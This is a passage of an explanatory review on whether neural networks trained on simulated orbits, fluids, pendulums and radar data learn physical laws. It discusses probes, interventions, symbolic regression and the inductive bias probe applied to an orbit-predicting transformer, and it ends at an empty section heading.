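# Do neural networks trained on physical data learn physical laws?

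## What are these networks trained on, and what could they learn from it?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Researchers have trained networks on records of physical systems, including planets in orbit, oscillating springs, turbulent fluids, and videos of falling objects. Many of these networks predict very accurately what a system will do next. Physicists make the same predictions from laws, which are short statements, such as Newton's law of gravitation, that hold for every system of a given kind. Researchers actively dispute whether a network that predicts well has learned to use something like the law or makes the same predictions another way.

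### States, trajectories and differential equations

The state of a system is the set of quantities that determine how it evolves next. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the state for planets under Newtonian mechanics as their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A trajectory is the sequence of a system's states or observations over time. Observations often leave out part of the state. For example, a list of a planet's positions omits masses and velocities, so a network that needs them has to infer them from the positions.

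A differential equation links the state to its rate of change. If the quantities vary only with time, the equation is an ordinary differential equation. For a planet at position r from a fixed sun it reads

d²r/dt² = −GM r/|r|³

The left side is the planet's acceleration. The right side is the pull towards the sun, which weakens with the square of the distance |r|. G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass.

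Heat and fluids need more, because temperature or velocity has a value at every point in space. Wanner (2010), in *Kepler, Newton and numerical analysis*, retraces how Joseph Fourier arrived at the equation for heat. Fourier imagined a row of molecules with temperatures v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, each exchanging heat with its two neighbours in proportion to the difference in temperature:

dvᵢ/dt = K[(vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ) − (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁)]

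As the spacing shrinks to zero, the bracket becomes a second derivative in space. The equation is then a partial differential equation, which involves rates of change in space as well as time. The state is now a field, which a computer stores as values on a grid.

Few of these equations have solutions that can be written as formulas, so computers advance the state in small time steps. In the simplest scheme, which Leonhard Euler published in 1768, each step adds velocity times step length to the position and acceleration times step length to the velocity.

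### Training on the next step

Solvers of this kind produce most of the training data. *Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large network of the same name for fluid-like systems, trained on nineteen simulated scenarios in fields from astrophysics to classical fluids. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2025) presents the General Physics Transformer, which was trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations of flows, shock waves and convection. Solvers therefore computed every simulated example from the law, but the law usually doesn't appear explicitly in the data or the training target.

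The network is trained to predict the next observation from a few successive ones, four snapshots in the case of the General Physics Transformer. The training procedure measures the error of each prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce it, over millions of examples. To predict further ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as input. A long prediction made this way is called a rollout. Errors carry over from each step to the next, so a rollout can drift far from the true path even when the one-step errors are tiny.

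A common score for predictions is R², the share of a quantity's variance that they explain. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

### How a position enters a transformer

Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer takes a sequence of items, represents each as a list of numbers, and updates these lists layer by layer with information from other items in the sequence. In language, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Physical measurements don't come divided into such units. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that a real-valued series has no standard token, and researchers have tried several substitutes.

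The simplest option is to feed in the numbers directly, without tokens. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) did this in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* with the positions and velocities of an oscillating spring. Vafa and colleagues instead divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The network predicts a coordinate by choosing one of these 7,000 tokens. Each bin is about 0.014 units wide, and the network cannot distinguish between positions within it. The network also starts with no information about which bins are neighbours, because every token starts from a random list of numbers, as Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Kepler to Newton*.

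*Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning (2025)* writes the values out as strings of digits for an ordinary language model to continue. For fluids, Wiesner and colleagues cut the fields into small blocks of space and time, called patches, and turn each one into a token.

### One planet, two methods

Good predictions don't settle whether a network has learned physical laws, as the example of a single planet shows. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at the origin, in units where GM = 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. The last two recorded positions are (0.98007, −0.19867) and (1, 0). The task is to predict the next one.

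One method uses the force. Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003), in *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, give the rule:

next position = 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its recent speed, so two positions can replace a position and a velocity. The last term bends the path. At distance 1 the acceleration toward the sun is 1, so the new x coordinate is 2 − 0.98007 − 0.04 = 0.97993. Isaac Newton used the same construction in the *Principia* (1687).

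The other method continues the curve without using mass or force, much as Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before anyone could explain them. The recorded points lie on a circle around the sun, each 0.2 radians further along than the last. The next point must therefore be at (cos 0.2, sin 0.2), so x is 0.98007.

The answers differ by 0.00013. The curve is in fact the more accurate of the two, since the force rule pays a small price for its finite time step. If the radius is one astronomical unit, both answers fall into the same one of Vafa and colleagues' bins, and training on those tokens would reward the two methods equally. Scores over a full orbit separate them no better:

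| Rule for the next position | Predicted x | R² for x over one orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the current position | 1.00000 | 0.960 |
| Continue in a straight line | 1.01993 | 0.998 |
| Straight line plus the sun's pull | 0.97993 | 0.99999998 |
| Continue the circle | 0.98007 | 1 |

Even the straight line, which ignores gravity, explains 99.8 per cent of the variance. Vafa and colleagues report an R² above 0.9999 for their orbit-predicting transformer. On this orbit, a score that high would exclude the first two rules but not distinguish between the last two.

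Telling the force rule apart from continuing the circle requires changing the situation. If the two recorded positions stay the same but a second fixed body with a tenth of the sun's mass sits at (2, 0) throughout, it pulls the planet outwards with an acceleration of 0.1. The force rule then gives x = 0.98393, while continuing the circle still gives 0.98007. This gap is about thirty times the earlier one but still inside one bin, so it would take another step or so to show in binned positions. Doubling the sun's mass instead moves the force rule's answer to 0.93993, three bins away from the circle's. In both cases the force rule's answer is within about 0.0003 of the true position.

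Testing a network with a different central mass is fair only if the network can't infer that mass from the planet's earlier positions. If the planet had been orbiting a heavier sun all along, its recorded positions would be further apart. With a long enough record, a curve-fitter could detect the faster motion and predict correctly, while a force rule with the old mass built in would fail.

According to OpenStax's *Gravity with More Than Two Bodies*, by 1840 Uranus was about 0.03° off its computed path, even after astronomers had allowed for Jupiter and Saturn. Someone with only a fitted curve could have refitted it to the new observations, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier had a force law, and each used it to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune less than a degree from the position Le Verrier had predicted.

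The methods also differ in which new questions they can answer. Doubling the planet's mass doubles the force on it but barely changes its path, so the force can't be determined from the shape of the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues based their main test on this idea, retraining an orbit-predicting transformer to output forces.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes an input. If the network uses the force rule, the acceleration should be somewhere among them.

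A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. Its R² measures how well the activations encode that quantity. But a probe can mislead, as it would for the planet above. On a circle of radius 1 with GM = 1, the planet's acceleration is exactly its position with the sign reversed, so a probe would appear to find the force in any network that only tracks the planet's position. Only data in which the orbital distance varies can distinguish force from position.

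Even then, a quantity that a probe can detect may play no part in the output. Experimenters can check this with an intervention, in which they alter the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a toy task, y = wx, in which a transformer has to infer w from examples. They altered the activations of 25 models to set w to 0.5. The output changed fully as predicted in four models and partly in five, and the intervention failed in the other sixteen. The technique also extends to large models. In *Physics Steering (2025)*, changing activations in Walrus along chosen directions steered its predictions in interpretable ways.

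Symbolic regression searches through combinations of operations, such as products, powers and sines, for a short formula that fits given data. If a network's force predictions follow Newton's law of gravitation, fitting them to the masses and distances this way should return a formula proportional to m₁m₂/r².

### Law or heuristic?

One hopeful view is that learning to predict accurately over enough cases pushes a network towards the law. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, write that such networks "must somehow learn regularities induced by the underlying physical laws". That is hard to deny, but the elliptical shape of an orbit is also such a regularity, and a network could learn it without learning the law. Wiesner and colleagues go further and hold that one model can learn general physical principles from data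 alone. They argue that the same initial state can develop quite differently under different laws, so a network trained on many systems has to infer the dynamics from the snapshots in its input. They also varied the time step and rescaled each dataset separately, so that the network has to infer time and length scales as well.

Some of the best evidence on this side comes from Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*. They studied how a heavy fluid mixes with a lighter one beneath it. In most laboratory experiments the mixing layer grows with a coefficient of about 0.06 to 0.07, roughly three times the value in idealised simulations. The team trained the foundation model Walrus further on six two-dimensional slices of such simulations, then gave it the opening frames of a real experiment. Later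 in the rollout its growth coefficient entered the laboratory range, near 0.07, although its training included no experimental data. In a separate test, a model trained on unstratified flow correctly predicted slower mixing when a stable density gradient opposed it. Memorised trajectories could not explain this, but a good rule of thumb for how large disturbances grow perhaps could, and the growth coefficient alone does not rule one out.

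Sceptics argue that a network can predict well using heuristics, rules that give right answers in a limited range of cases without following the general law. Next-step training rewards the right output regardless of how the network produces it. If every training example is an undisturbed ellipse, representing forces doesn't improve a network's predictions, and in the example above it would make them slightly less accurate. Vafa and colleagues interpret their orbit results this way. Liu and colleagues, who have trained both Keplerian and Newtonian transformers, call prediction necessary but not sufficient for a world model, an internal representation of a system's states and how they change.

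Both sides accept that a network can make predictions without learning the law when the data allow it. They disagree about how often real training sets allow this, and about networks' inductive bias, which is the kind of function a network tends to learn when several fit the data equally well. These are empirical questions, and the answers may vary by system and architecture.

Whether networks learn physical laws matters for scientific discovery. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) notes that researchers already use predictive models to estimate the properties of chemical compounds that nobody has made. Some also hope to extract unknown laws from these models. Liu and colleagues doubt that anyone will trust an architecture to find unknown laws if it cannot recover the known ones. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues already treat their model's behaviour as evidence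 in a long-running dispute over whether starting conditions explain the gap between simulated and laboratory mixing. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurately the model has learned the dynamics.

The question also matters in practice to engineers, who want neural simulators as fast substitutes for solvers, often for conditions that nobody has simulated and that have no reference answer. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, argue that a model deserves trust across a law's whole range only if its internal computation uses the law across that range. A heuristic may be just as accurate on every available test and then fail without warning on a new case where it doesn't hold.

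## What would count as having learned a law?

Researchers use different standards for whether a network has learned a law, and some of their disagreements come from this. The table lists six standards, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with a case where the standard is met but the law has not been learned.

| Standard | A case that meets it without the law |
|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | A table of recorded planet positions, looked up by date |
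| Accuracy out of distribution (outside the range of the training data) | Kepler's ellipses, tried on larger orbits than any in the training data |
| The law's quantities are readable from the activations | An untrained network whose activations still carry the input positions |
| The network uses those quantities | A video model that relies on objects' positions but makes them fall wrongly |
| Correct behaviour throughout the law's domain of validity | A patchwork of special rules that together cover every kind of orbit |
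| Transfer to new tasks | A network that sees so many examples of the new task that it learns the law then |

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, reject the first standard. A program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored list of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game. Requiring accuracy out of distribution rules out such lists, but whether it also reveals a missing law depends on how the test cases differ from the training data. Closed orbits around a single star are ellipses whatever their size, so a network that had learned only to fit ellipses could pass a test on larger orbits without having learned a force law. Adding a second heavy body to the test would expose this.

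### What a probe can establish

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) defines learning a world model as a non-trivial recovery of the hidden variables that generate the data. It is hard to say which recoveries are non-trivial. Suppose a network receives a planet's positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ at intervals of h. The planet's latest velocity is roughly (x₃ − x₂)/h, and its recent acceleration is roughly (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/h². Both are weighted sums of the inputs, so a linear probe would find them in the raw data without the network.

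Li and colleagues generalize the point using a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a system's state has n variables, then 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover it directly from the input.

Probes need two further controls. In the first, the experimenter retrains the probe with shuffled labels, so that each set of activations is paired with the wrong answer. A probe that still scores well is fitting noise. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled targets. In the second control, the experimenter trains a probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights, which shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture.

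A probe can pass one control and fail the other. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports probes that could read chemical properties, such as size and polarity, from a network that designs molecules. The probes passed the shuffled-label control, but an untrained copy of the network gave almost the same scores, within 0.005 for drug-likeness, so training had contributed almost nothing to them.

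*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) applied both controls to Wan 2.2, a video-generation model, using simulated scenes of objects that fall, bounce and collide. A linear probe could read an object's position and contacts from the first block of the network onwards. Probes on the untrained version also scored above chance, because the input's layout already contains spatial information, but probes on the trained version did clearly better. Probes read velocity, which is also part of the Newtonian state, poorly throughout the network.

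### Presence is not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Li and colleagues describe a network whose activations have two parts. The first part holds the state of the world, but the later layers use only the second. A probe on the first part succeeds even though that part never affects the output.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, found something close to this in practice. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and used a probe to find the direction in its activations that encodes energy. They then replaced the value along that direction with the value from a different state, ran the network one step forward, and measured how well the change in output correlated with the difference in energy. The probe read energy with an R² of 1.00, but the change in output was almost uncorrelated with the difference in energy (−0.01).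 In Poseidon-B, a pretrained model of fluids with 158 million parameters, the probe read kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, and the correlation was 0.06.

These results distinguish between a network containing a quantity and using it, but they aren't evidence that either network lacks the law. Newton's second law gives a pendulum's next state from its angle and angular velocity, without calculating the energy. A fair test of use has to target quantities that the law needs for the task. Swapping one direction can also fail to detect that a network uses a quantity if the network holds several copies of it, as Liao and Cao acknowledge, although they found no sign that the network used energy even when they swapped up to sixteen directions.

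The distinction matters most when a network can take a shortcut. Liao and Cao compared twelve models on an artificial task with a built-in shortcut, and a probe could read the right quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. Six models relied on the shortcut and averaged 0.14 accuracy out of distribution, while the six that used the quantity scored 1.00. Swapping activations distinguished the two groups before the out-of-distribution test.

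A model can use a physical quantity without having learned the law that governs it. When Jain and Wu deleted the directions that encode position from the activations of the video model Wan, its error rose far more than when they deleted random directions or other directions with the same variance. So Wan uses position. Yet the objects in its videos strayed from the simulated path by an average of 2.64 times the distance they should have travelled. Some of that deviation may reflect details that the first frame and the text description leave open. But all eight video models in the study did worst on free fall, although it involves only one moving object.

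### LAWFUL and the Doppler relation

Behaviour throughout a law's domain is hard to test because the domain contains infinitely many cases. Chen and colleagues designed their framework LAWFUL for this, after identifying four gaps in existing methods:

- Interventions compared networks with laws on a few discrete pairs of cases, and no measure covered a continuous range.
- No procedure checked whether a circuit, the set of components that carries out a computation, works wherever the law holds.
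- None verified that a circuit respects what the law forbids or leaves unchanged.
- None measured how a derived quantity, such as velocity, passes from component to component.

LAWFUL addresses the first two and makes a start on the others.

The test case is a small transformer that turns motion capture into radar. Its input is the positions of 53 reflective markers on a walking person, and its output is the spectrum that a radar would record. The Doppler relation connects them:

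f = 2v/λ

Here v is a marker's speed along the radar's line of sight, λ is the radar's wavelength and f is the resulting frequency shift. The training data list neither v nor f.

Chen and colleagues multiplied all motion along the line of sight by a factor α and left the sideways motion alone. If the relation holds, the average frequency of the predicted spectrum should also change by the factor α. For each α they fitted the slope m of the new average frequencies against the original ones, both for the network and for the law, and compared the slopes with a score built like R²:

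score = 1 − Σ(m_network − m_law)² / Σ(m_law − average m_law)²

The network scored 0.988 for α between −1.16 and 1.16 (negative values of α reverse the motion). When the researchers removed the line-of-sight motion and scaled only the sideways motion, the output barely changed, as the law requires.

These results describe the network's behaviour. To find which components produce it, Chen and colleagues ran the network on the original motion but replaced some components' activations with those from the scaled motion. Replacing the activations of nine of the eighteen components recovered 91 per cent of the score. Putting activations from an unrelated stretch of movement into the same nine components did not have this effect.

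Probes could barely recover line-of-sight velocity from the activations entering the part of the network that compares moments in time (R² of 0.019). Attention heads in that part move information between moments. No single head gave an R² above 0.213, but the circuit's heads together reached 0.761. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads compute velocity by comparing positions at different times. Probes also partly recovered velocity from the nine components outside the circuit (0.35), which hardly responded to the scaling, so here too information could be present without being used.

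This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict can come to use a physical relation, but the test covers a narrow range. It stops at 1.16 times the fastest body motion in training, which was 2.24 metres per second, because the radar resolves speeds only up to 2.6 metres per second. The network departs from the Doppler relation outside the tested range, although the relation itself holds at much higher speeds. The relation is also a straight line through the origin, which is about the easiest kind of law to extend, and every test rescaled the whole body at once.

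### Transfer, and the cost of testing it

Researchers usually test transfer by retraining a network on a related task, as Vafa and colleagues did when they moved from orbits to forces. Success is weak evidence if the retraining used many examples, because with enough of them even an untrained network would learn the new task. A network that fails may still have learned the law before it was retrained. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation, such as retraining, corrupts the physics a network has learned, and it argues for using linear probes instead.

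### Understanding by degrees

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats the matter as one of degree. On this philosophical account, which requires neither language nor consciousness, a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
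- Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target, such as fixed rules for turning a date into an input and an output into an angle in the sky.
- The system itself can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. A probe that a researcher attaches later doesn't count.

Freeborn defines memorising through compression. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out in full, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D|H) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis compresses the data if

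L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D)

A lookup table never compresses its data, because it grows with every observation. Compression alone is not enough for understanding, since a shortcut that happens to work on the training data also compresses them.

A law can be learned to different degrees, as the history of work on planetary motion shows. Tycho Brahe could interpolate between recorded positions of Mars. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, Newton derived the ellipse from an inverse-square force, and Carl Friedrich Gauss related the inverse square to a field spreading evenly through three-dimensional space. Freeborn imitated the first two stages with networks trained on some of Brahe's observations. One network mapped dates directly to Mars's longitude and latitude. It interpolated well and reproduced the planet's apparent backward loops, but it contained no orbit. The other adjusted the parameters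 of an ellipse and calculated the angles from those. Its fitted ellipse had an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, against modern values of about 0.093 and 687. Freeborn had built the ellipse in, as the paper acknowledges, so the experiment is better evidence that choosing the right variables matters than of what networks discover unaided.

On this account, a network that predicts orbits by tracking ellipses understands something about orbits but lacks Newton's law. Freeborn expects such cases to be common. The paper's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" holds that networks typically capture real regularities in separate pieces, each reliable over a limited range of cases, using variables that don't match those of physics.

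### Does interpretability explain the world?

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, doubt that looking inside predictive networks is a reliable way to find laws. They argue that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that because ordinary training doesn't push a network to organise what it learns into reusable mechanisms, researchers can't count on extracting any afterwards. The results they cite are mixed. In protein models, researchers found features that match known binding sites and structural motifs. In models of single cells, attention patterns reflected which genes are active together, but not which genes regulate which. Their starkest example is the orbit-predicting transformer of Vafa and colleagues.

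Posner and colleagues are right that a finding about a network becomes a finding about nature only when someone checks it against nature. But the radar transformer is a counterexample to the stronger claim. It was under no special pressure to learn mechanisms, and researchers using interpretability methods still found a circuit in it that follows the Doppler relation. The failures that Posner and colleagues list may therefore be specific to particular networks.

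Their argument is stronger for laws that nobody knows yet. Chen and colleagues already knew the formula and scored the network against it, and biologists could recognise binding sites because they already had the concept. With an unknown law, researchers would get at best a hypothesis from examining the inside of a network, and they would need new experiments to test it.

### Formula or behaviour?

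A network that used a patchwork of rules covering every possible orbit would make exactly the same predictions as Newton's law. Whether it would count as having learned the law depends on whether learning a law requires representing something like a compact formula.

The case for judging learning by behaviour begins with Freeborn's argument that someone who catches a ball has a grasp of how balls move without using any equation. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows formally that a model of the environment can be extracted from a general agent's choices, and that the agent needs a more accurate model as its performance improves or its goals become more complex. If behaviour across enough tasks determines the model, it is unclear what also requiring a formula would add. A lookup table could not imitate such breadth in physics. Three bodies moving in a plane have six position coordinates.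 At 7,000 bins per coordinate, the resolution that Vafa and colleagues used, a table would need about 10²³ entries for the positions alone, so any network that was right across the whole domain would have to exploit regularities.

The case for requiring a formula is that nobody can test a network over the whole domain. Freeborn points out that networks with the most common activation function, the ReLU, compute functions made of many flat pieces. Suppose one of them fits the sun's pull, 1/r², with short straight segments between r = 1 and r = 10. With enough segments, it would pass any test in that range. But if the last segment continued past r = 10, the predicted pull would drop to zero near r = 15 and then become a repulsion. The formula gives an attraction at every distance. It can also be rearranged to answer other questions, such as how heavy the sun must be to hold a planet in a given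 orbit. Posner and colleagues regard being both compact and reusable in this way as the mark of a good explanation, though they accept that machine discovery need not use symbols.

A network that behaved correctly across a law's whole domain would count as having learned the law. Since tests can only sample that domain, a compact mechanism inside the network is the best reason to expect correct behaviour in untested cases. The mechanism need not resemble an equation. In the radar transformer, for example, velocity is spread over several attention heads. An orbit-predicting network could spread its representation of forces over many components and still count as having learned Newton's law, provided that altering those components changed the predicted path as the law requires, including for masses and distances absent from its training.

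## Does a model that predicts orbits use Newton's law on new tasks?

Newton's law determines more than where a planet will go next, and Vafa and colleagues used this to test the orbit-predicting transformer. They trained it briefly on new tasks that are simple for anyone who knows the masses, positions and velocities involved, then checked its predictions for the answers they had withheld. It did badly, and they concluded that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics. In 2026 other researchers challenged this kind of conclusion, and the dispute is about the details of the test.

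### How the inductive bias probe works

The probe is named after inductive bias, a learner's preference for some functions over others that fit its data equally well. Such a preference can suit only some problems because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when results are averaged over every function that could have produced the data.

A world model also singles out some functions. Vafa and colleagues define it as a set of states together with a mapping φ that assigns each input x a state φ(x). A function obeys the world model if its output depends on the input only through the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some g. If two recorded orbits end in the same state, every such function gives them the same output. A network that has learned the world model should therefore lean towards these functions when it has few examples to go on. The probe measures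 this in four steps:

1. Pick a random function of the state and use it to label a small set of inputs.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on these examples, which means continuing its training from the weights it already has.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random functions, 100 times in the paper, and check which inputs receive matching predictions across the copies.

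Many functions of the state can fit a few examples, so no single prediction is right or wrong, and only the pattern of predictions across copies of the model matters.

The team prefers this to reading the state from a network's activations, because an ordinary probe may find information there that the network doesn't use on a new task. The probe's results can also depend on how researchers describe the state. In networks trained on the board game Othello, results differed when researchers described pieces by colour and when they described them by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

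### Two scores and a small example

The simplest version has a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1. It yields two scores:

- **R-IB**, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- **D-IB**, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is 1 minus how often two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

Suppose that inputs A and B share a state, C is in another, and four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

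| Input | State | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A and B match in three of the four copies, so R-IB is 3/4. A matches C in three copies and B matches C in two, an average of 5/8, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. Neither score means much alone. For example, a network that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

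The ideal raw D-IB is 1/2, because the labels are coin tosses, so two different states get the same label half the time. The published tables use rescaled scores, and the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of the scale. In the main table's caption, 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to an uninformative model, but in an appendix, 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing. The same appendix sentence also describes large values as a stronger bias towards the state, which contradicts its own scale. The results fit the caption, because on the appendix's scale every network would have a stronger bias towards the state before pretraining than after it in a simple navigation task.

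The simplest rescaling that fits the caption is 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, which turns the example's scores into 0.5 and 0.75. Pure guessing would then score 0 on R-IB but a perfect 1 on D-IB. An untrained recurrent network comes close to these values in Othello, with scores of 0.228 and 0.990.

For planets, outputs are continuous and states are rarely identical, so the general version of the probe replaces matching with predictability:

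Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[loss(h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ))]

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and E_D is the average over datasets. The function h, chosen from an allowed set, turns the prediction for xᵢ into a guess at the prediction for xⱼ. This quantity, the extrapolative predictability, is 0 when the guesses are always exact and becomes more negative as they get worse. Vafa and colleagues also compute it for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state as its input, and plot the network's values against the oracle's. If the network extrapolates like the oracle, the points fall on the diagonal.

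If the loss in the small example is squared error and h leaves predictions unchanged, the network's value is −1/4 for the pair in the same state and averages −3/8 for the pairs in different states. An oracle's value would be 0 for the pair in the same state and, over many datasets, −1/2 for pairs in different states. The network's predictions therefore vary too much within a state and too little between states.

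### The orbit experiment

The transformer has 109 million parameters. Its training data, 20 billion tokens in total, covers 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Half the sequences record positions every week and half every six months. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every planet follows a perfect ellipse, and they solved Kepler's equation to find where on its ellipse each planet is at a given time.

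On new systems, the transformer's R² was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and at 100 steps it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

In the probe, six numbers describe the state of a planet and its star: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. Each of the 100 datasets had 100 examples, labelled with a random weighted sum of these six numbers. The team drew 50 candidate sums for each dataset and kept the one that best preserved the distances between states. The fine-tuned copies extrapolated differently from the oracle. They often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states, and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

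This rules out a bias towards simple functions of those six numbers, but a network could describe the same orbit with different numbers. An ellipse's size, shape and orientation, together with the planet's place on it and its period, carry the same information as position, velocity and the star's mass. If a network stored orbits in that form, a weighted sum of positions and velocities would be a complicated function of the stored numbers, and the network might extrapolate it badly from 100 examples. The continuous version of the probe has this problem, but the finite version avoids it because it depends only on whether two states are equal.

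The team then tested force directly by fine-tuning the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force vector at 1 per cent of the recorded positions and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. An oracle with the same share of labels did well by averaging the forces at the two labelled points whose true states were most similar to that of the point being predicted. The oracle contains no law of gravity and succeeds because similar states have similar forces. Passing this test therefore requires a network to organise its inputs by Newtonian state, but not to know Newton's law.

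### Five formulas from one network

A larger test used the strength of the force alone. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 systems of one planet and one star, then collected its predictions for 1,000 others. They drew five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies, and used symbolic regression to look for a short formula in each. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ the star's and r the distance. The search returned something different every time:

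| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | Heavier stars pull less |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | The force is practically the same everywhere |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Only the planet's mass matters, and erratically |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | The force changes sign as distance grows |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | Only the star's mass matters |

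The second formula's value varies by only a few parts in a million, despite its complicated form, because planets in these simulations have at most 0.001 times the Sun's mass.

According to the paper's appendix, all five samples come from one pool of predictions by one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. This suggests a more modest reading than the team's conclusion that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five unrelated formulas mainly show that no short formula fits the network's function well. That function still isn't Newton's law, because the same procedure recovered the law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

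The fine-tuning was also hard. Planet masses in these systems span a factor of 10,000 and orbit sizes a factor of 140, so the forces vary more than a billionfold. Training on squared error mostly rewards getting the few largest forces right. This doesn't affect the oracle, which only looks up and averages neighbouring values.

### Can a planet's own mass be inferred from its path?

A more basic objection is that the force depends on the planet's mass, m₁, which barely affects its path. The simulated star stays practically still and the planets don't pull on one another, so even an exact orbital period would determine only the sum of the planet's and the star's masses. No network could recover m₁ from the trajectory, however much physics it had learned, whereas the oracle receives m₁ as part of the state.

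This objection doesn't affect the test on force vectors in our solar system, because Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length 1, which cancels both masses. The Earth's scaled force stays between about 0.94 and 1, so the correct answer is little more than the direction of the sun. In the 100-dataset probe, a planet's mass would add almost nothing to a weighted sum that includes positions of tens of astronomical units, unless the team rescaled the six numbers first. The objection is serious for the five formulas, because they come from forces that the team did not rescale.

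To deal with this, they added two labelled points from each test system to the fine-tuning data, so that a network could infer that system's constant masses. They also trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with masses between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, recorded relative to their common centre of mass. Both bodies then move visibly, so the ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the speed of the orbit gives their total mass.

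This transformer also did poorly on the probe, even in an easier version where it only had to extend sequences it had already seen partly labeled. Its formula for force was m₁/eʳ, which is wrong but does grow with one of the masses and fall with distance. The hidden mass may therefore explain some of the strangeness of the five formulas, but it can't explain the whole failure.

### Language models given the same kind of task

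In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a smaller test of three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they used in-context learning. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet around a sun at the origin, with a numerical "outcome" for ten of them. The model had to supply the missing outcomes, which the prompt did not label as forces.

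The masses are constant within a system, so anyone who suspects an inverse-square law needs only one known outcome to predict the others, and a second to check the guess. In the prompt the paper prints, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the squared distance, 728.3, gives a constant of 0.0212. The last position, (−20.28, −15.66), has a squared distance of 656.5, so its outcome should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

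Most of the models' predictions over five such systems were poor. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it is relevant to interpreting the orbit transformer. All three models had been trained on a lot of text about gravitation and could state Newton's law on request. A model can therefore have the law in some form and still fail a task of this kind because it doesn't apply it.

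### Grouping states by their legal moves

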